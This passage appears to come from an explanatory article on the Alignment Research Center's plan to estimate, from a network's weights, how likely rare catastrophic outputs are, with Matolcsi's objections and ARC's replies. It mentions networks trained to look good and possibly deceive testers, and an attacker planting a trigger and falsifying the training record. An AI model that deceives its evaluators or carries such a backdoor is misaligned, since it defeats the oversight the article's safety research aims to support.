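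For example, suppose a and b are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and c is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that stops at second order would treat all three as independent and give a probability of 1/8 that they all equal +1. The true probability is 1/4, because c is +1 whenever a and b both are. Training could produce a network whose output depends on this kind of pattern among far more than three units.

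ARC's planned solution describes the function from the input to the network's final sum as a high-degree polynomial. The explanation π contains the polynomial's coefficients, arranged by degree, which an algorithm could learn as the network trains. An infinite series built from these coefficients then gives the average output. In 2025, ARC could approximate the series by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method that would work when the size difference was less extreme.

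A real policy has many trained layers, and its inputs are not normally distributed. It also acts repeatedly with the same weights, so the policy and its environment together resemble a recurrent network. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights lets complicated structure arise more easily.

### When the explanation is incomplete

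An estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation leaves out something important. In the example with three conditions, suppose that one input in 10 million has a feature that makes all three true at once. Each condition still holds once in a million inputs, so the separate measurements look the same. But the true probability of catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁷, so the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of at least 100 billion. There is a 74% chance that none of the 3 million runs would include the feature.

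Missing structure can also make an estimate too high, for example if two of the conditions can never hold together. A mechanistic estimate can therefore be wrong in either direction, whereas the over-approximations in formal verification can only overstate the risk. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check that π is true or complete, and its error limit applies only on average.

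*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. Analysing only the finished network would be hopeless if someone had scrambled its weights thoroughly enough, and most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A user who downloads a policy would need the training record from whoever trained it, and an attacker who had planted a trigger could withhold or falsify that record.

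According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign for the programme.

### Correlations in the world

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plan. One of his objections is that the probability of a catastrophe can depend on correlations that exist in the world but not in the model. The center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his three critical posts.

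Suppose an analysis shows that a language model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, each property appears in two. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2 × 10⁻⁴)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always coincide, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as high. The true probability depends on how often the properties coincide in the prompts people write, which may not be possible to work out from the model's weights.

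If the properties always coincided, the tester would have noticed, because the same two prompts would have had all three. Partial overlap is harder to detect. If a tenth of the prompts with any one property have all three, the probability that a prompt has all three is 2 × 10⁻⁵. A sample of 10,000 prompts then has an 82% chance of containing none of these prompts, and the estimate that assumes independence is 2.5 million times too low.

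According to Matolcsi, ARC replied that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned. If the model represents the link between untruth and unkindness in its weights, a good explanation should include it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but argues that it makes the estimates much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, since there is generally no reason for a model to represent how often its own odd failures occur.

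*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a newer reply, in which testers may learn about the inputs from samples as long as they analyse the network mechanistically. This is because training has optimised the network to look good, and possibly to deceive people, whereas nothing has optimised the world in that way. For instance, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown average, testers can estimate that average from samples and then calculate the network's mean output.

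In Matolcsi's example, testers could measure how the three properties vary together across all 10,000 prompts, including mild cases, and calculate how often the extremes should occur together. That calculation assumes that ordinary and extreme prompts follow the same pattern, which testers can barely check with this sample. The reply also assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs to cause harm. According to its researcher, ARC has spent little time on these problems so far.

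### Whose distribution?

Matolcsi's example concerns a distribution that testers can sample. The formal statement of the matching sampling principle is narrower, because x is drawn uniformly from bit strings. The results for MLPs use normally distributed inputs. An estimate that is accurate under either of these two distributions may poorly predict how often catastrophes occur in deployment.

ARC replies in *Competing with sampling* that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, and that the estimator can treat this generator as part of the network. But the generator has also learned from real data, so the estimator needs an explanation of how the generator works too. A commenter on Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, objects that this only moves the problem to another network. The estimate also applies only to the generator's distribution.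 If the generator never produces a certain sensor fault or an attacker's signal, a perfect estimate can be zero for a policy that fails whenever either appears.

Training a model to lower the estimate may help when the differences between training and deployment are less extreme. Wu and colleagues suggest that it could teach the model to avoid a rare dangerous event that ordinary training never samples. The benefit would remain if the event became more common in deployment. The method would not help with events that have almost no probability in training, because they would barely affect the estimate.

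The factors of RSA-2048 are such a case, and ARC accepts that a complete method must handle them. It wants the adversary to be able to describe distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "pairs of numbers whose product is RSA-2048". An estimator might then work out what the model does with such a pair without having one. ARC has not published a way to do this.

### From estimates to safe systems

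A good estimator would be only one part of ARC's plan. The estimate counts only what the detector labels as catastrophic, and a model more capable than its detector might produce catastrophic outputs that the detector misses. ARC hopes to catch these by checking whether an output looks acceptable for the usual reasons, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also describes the question of what to train the system to do as the most neglected part of the agenda.

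Matolcsi thinks the whole plan is unlikely to work, but that the research has a decent chance of producing some useful technique. Replying to his post, one person at ARC agrees that the goal is daunting and expects a general method of explaining neural networks to be useful even if the current applications have to change. In the 2026 statement *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and makes it the main focus of the next six months.

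In a longer reply from 2026, someone who had recently returned to ARC argues that the plan has become bolder and easier to prove wrong. In 2025 ARC still thought it might have to accept some facts about a network's behaviour without explaining them. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, meaning one that involves no unknown data from the outside world. In chess, for example, an estimator should be able to predict from a trained network's weights how much losing its queen lowers its win rate against a given opponent, and to do this more accurately than playing out the games would. ARC's published methods have so far beaten sampling only on random problems and random networks.
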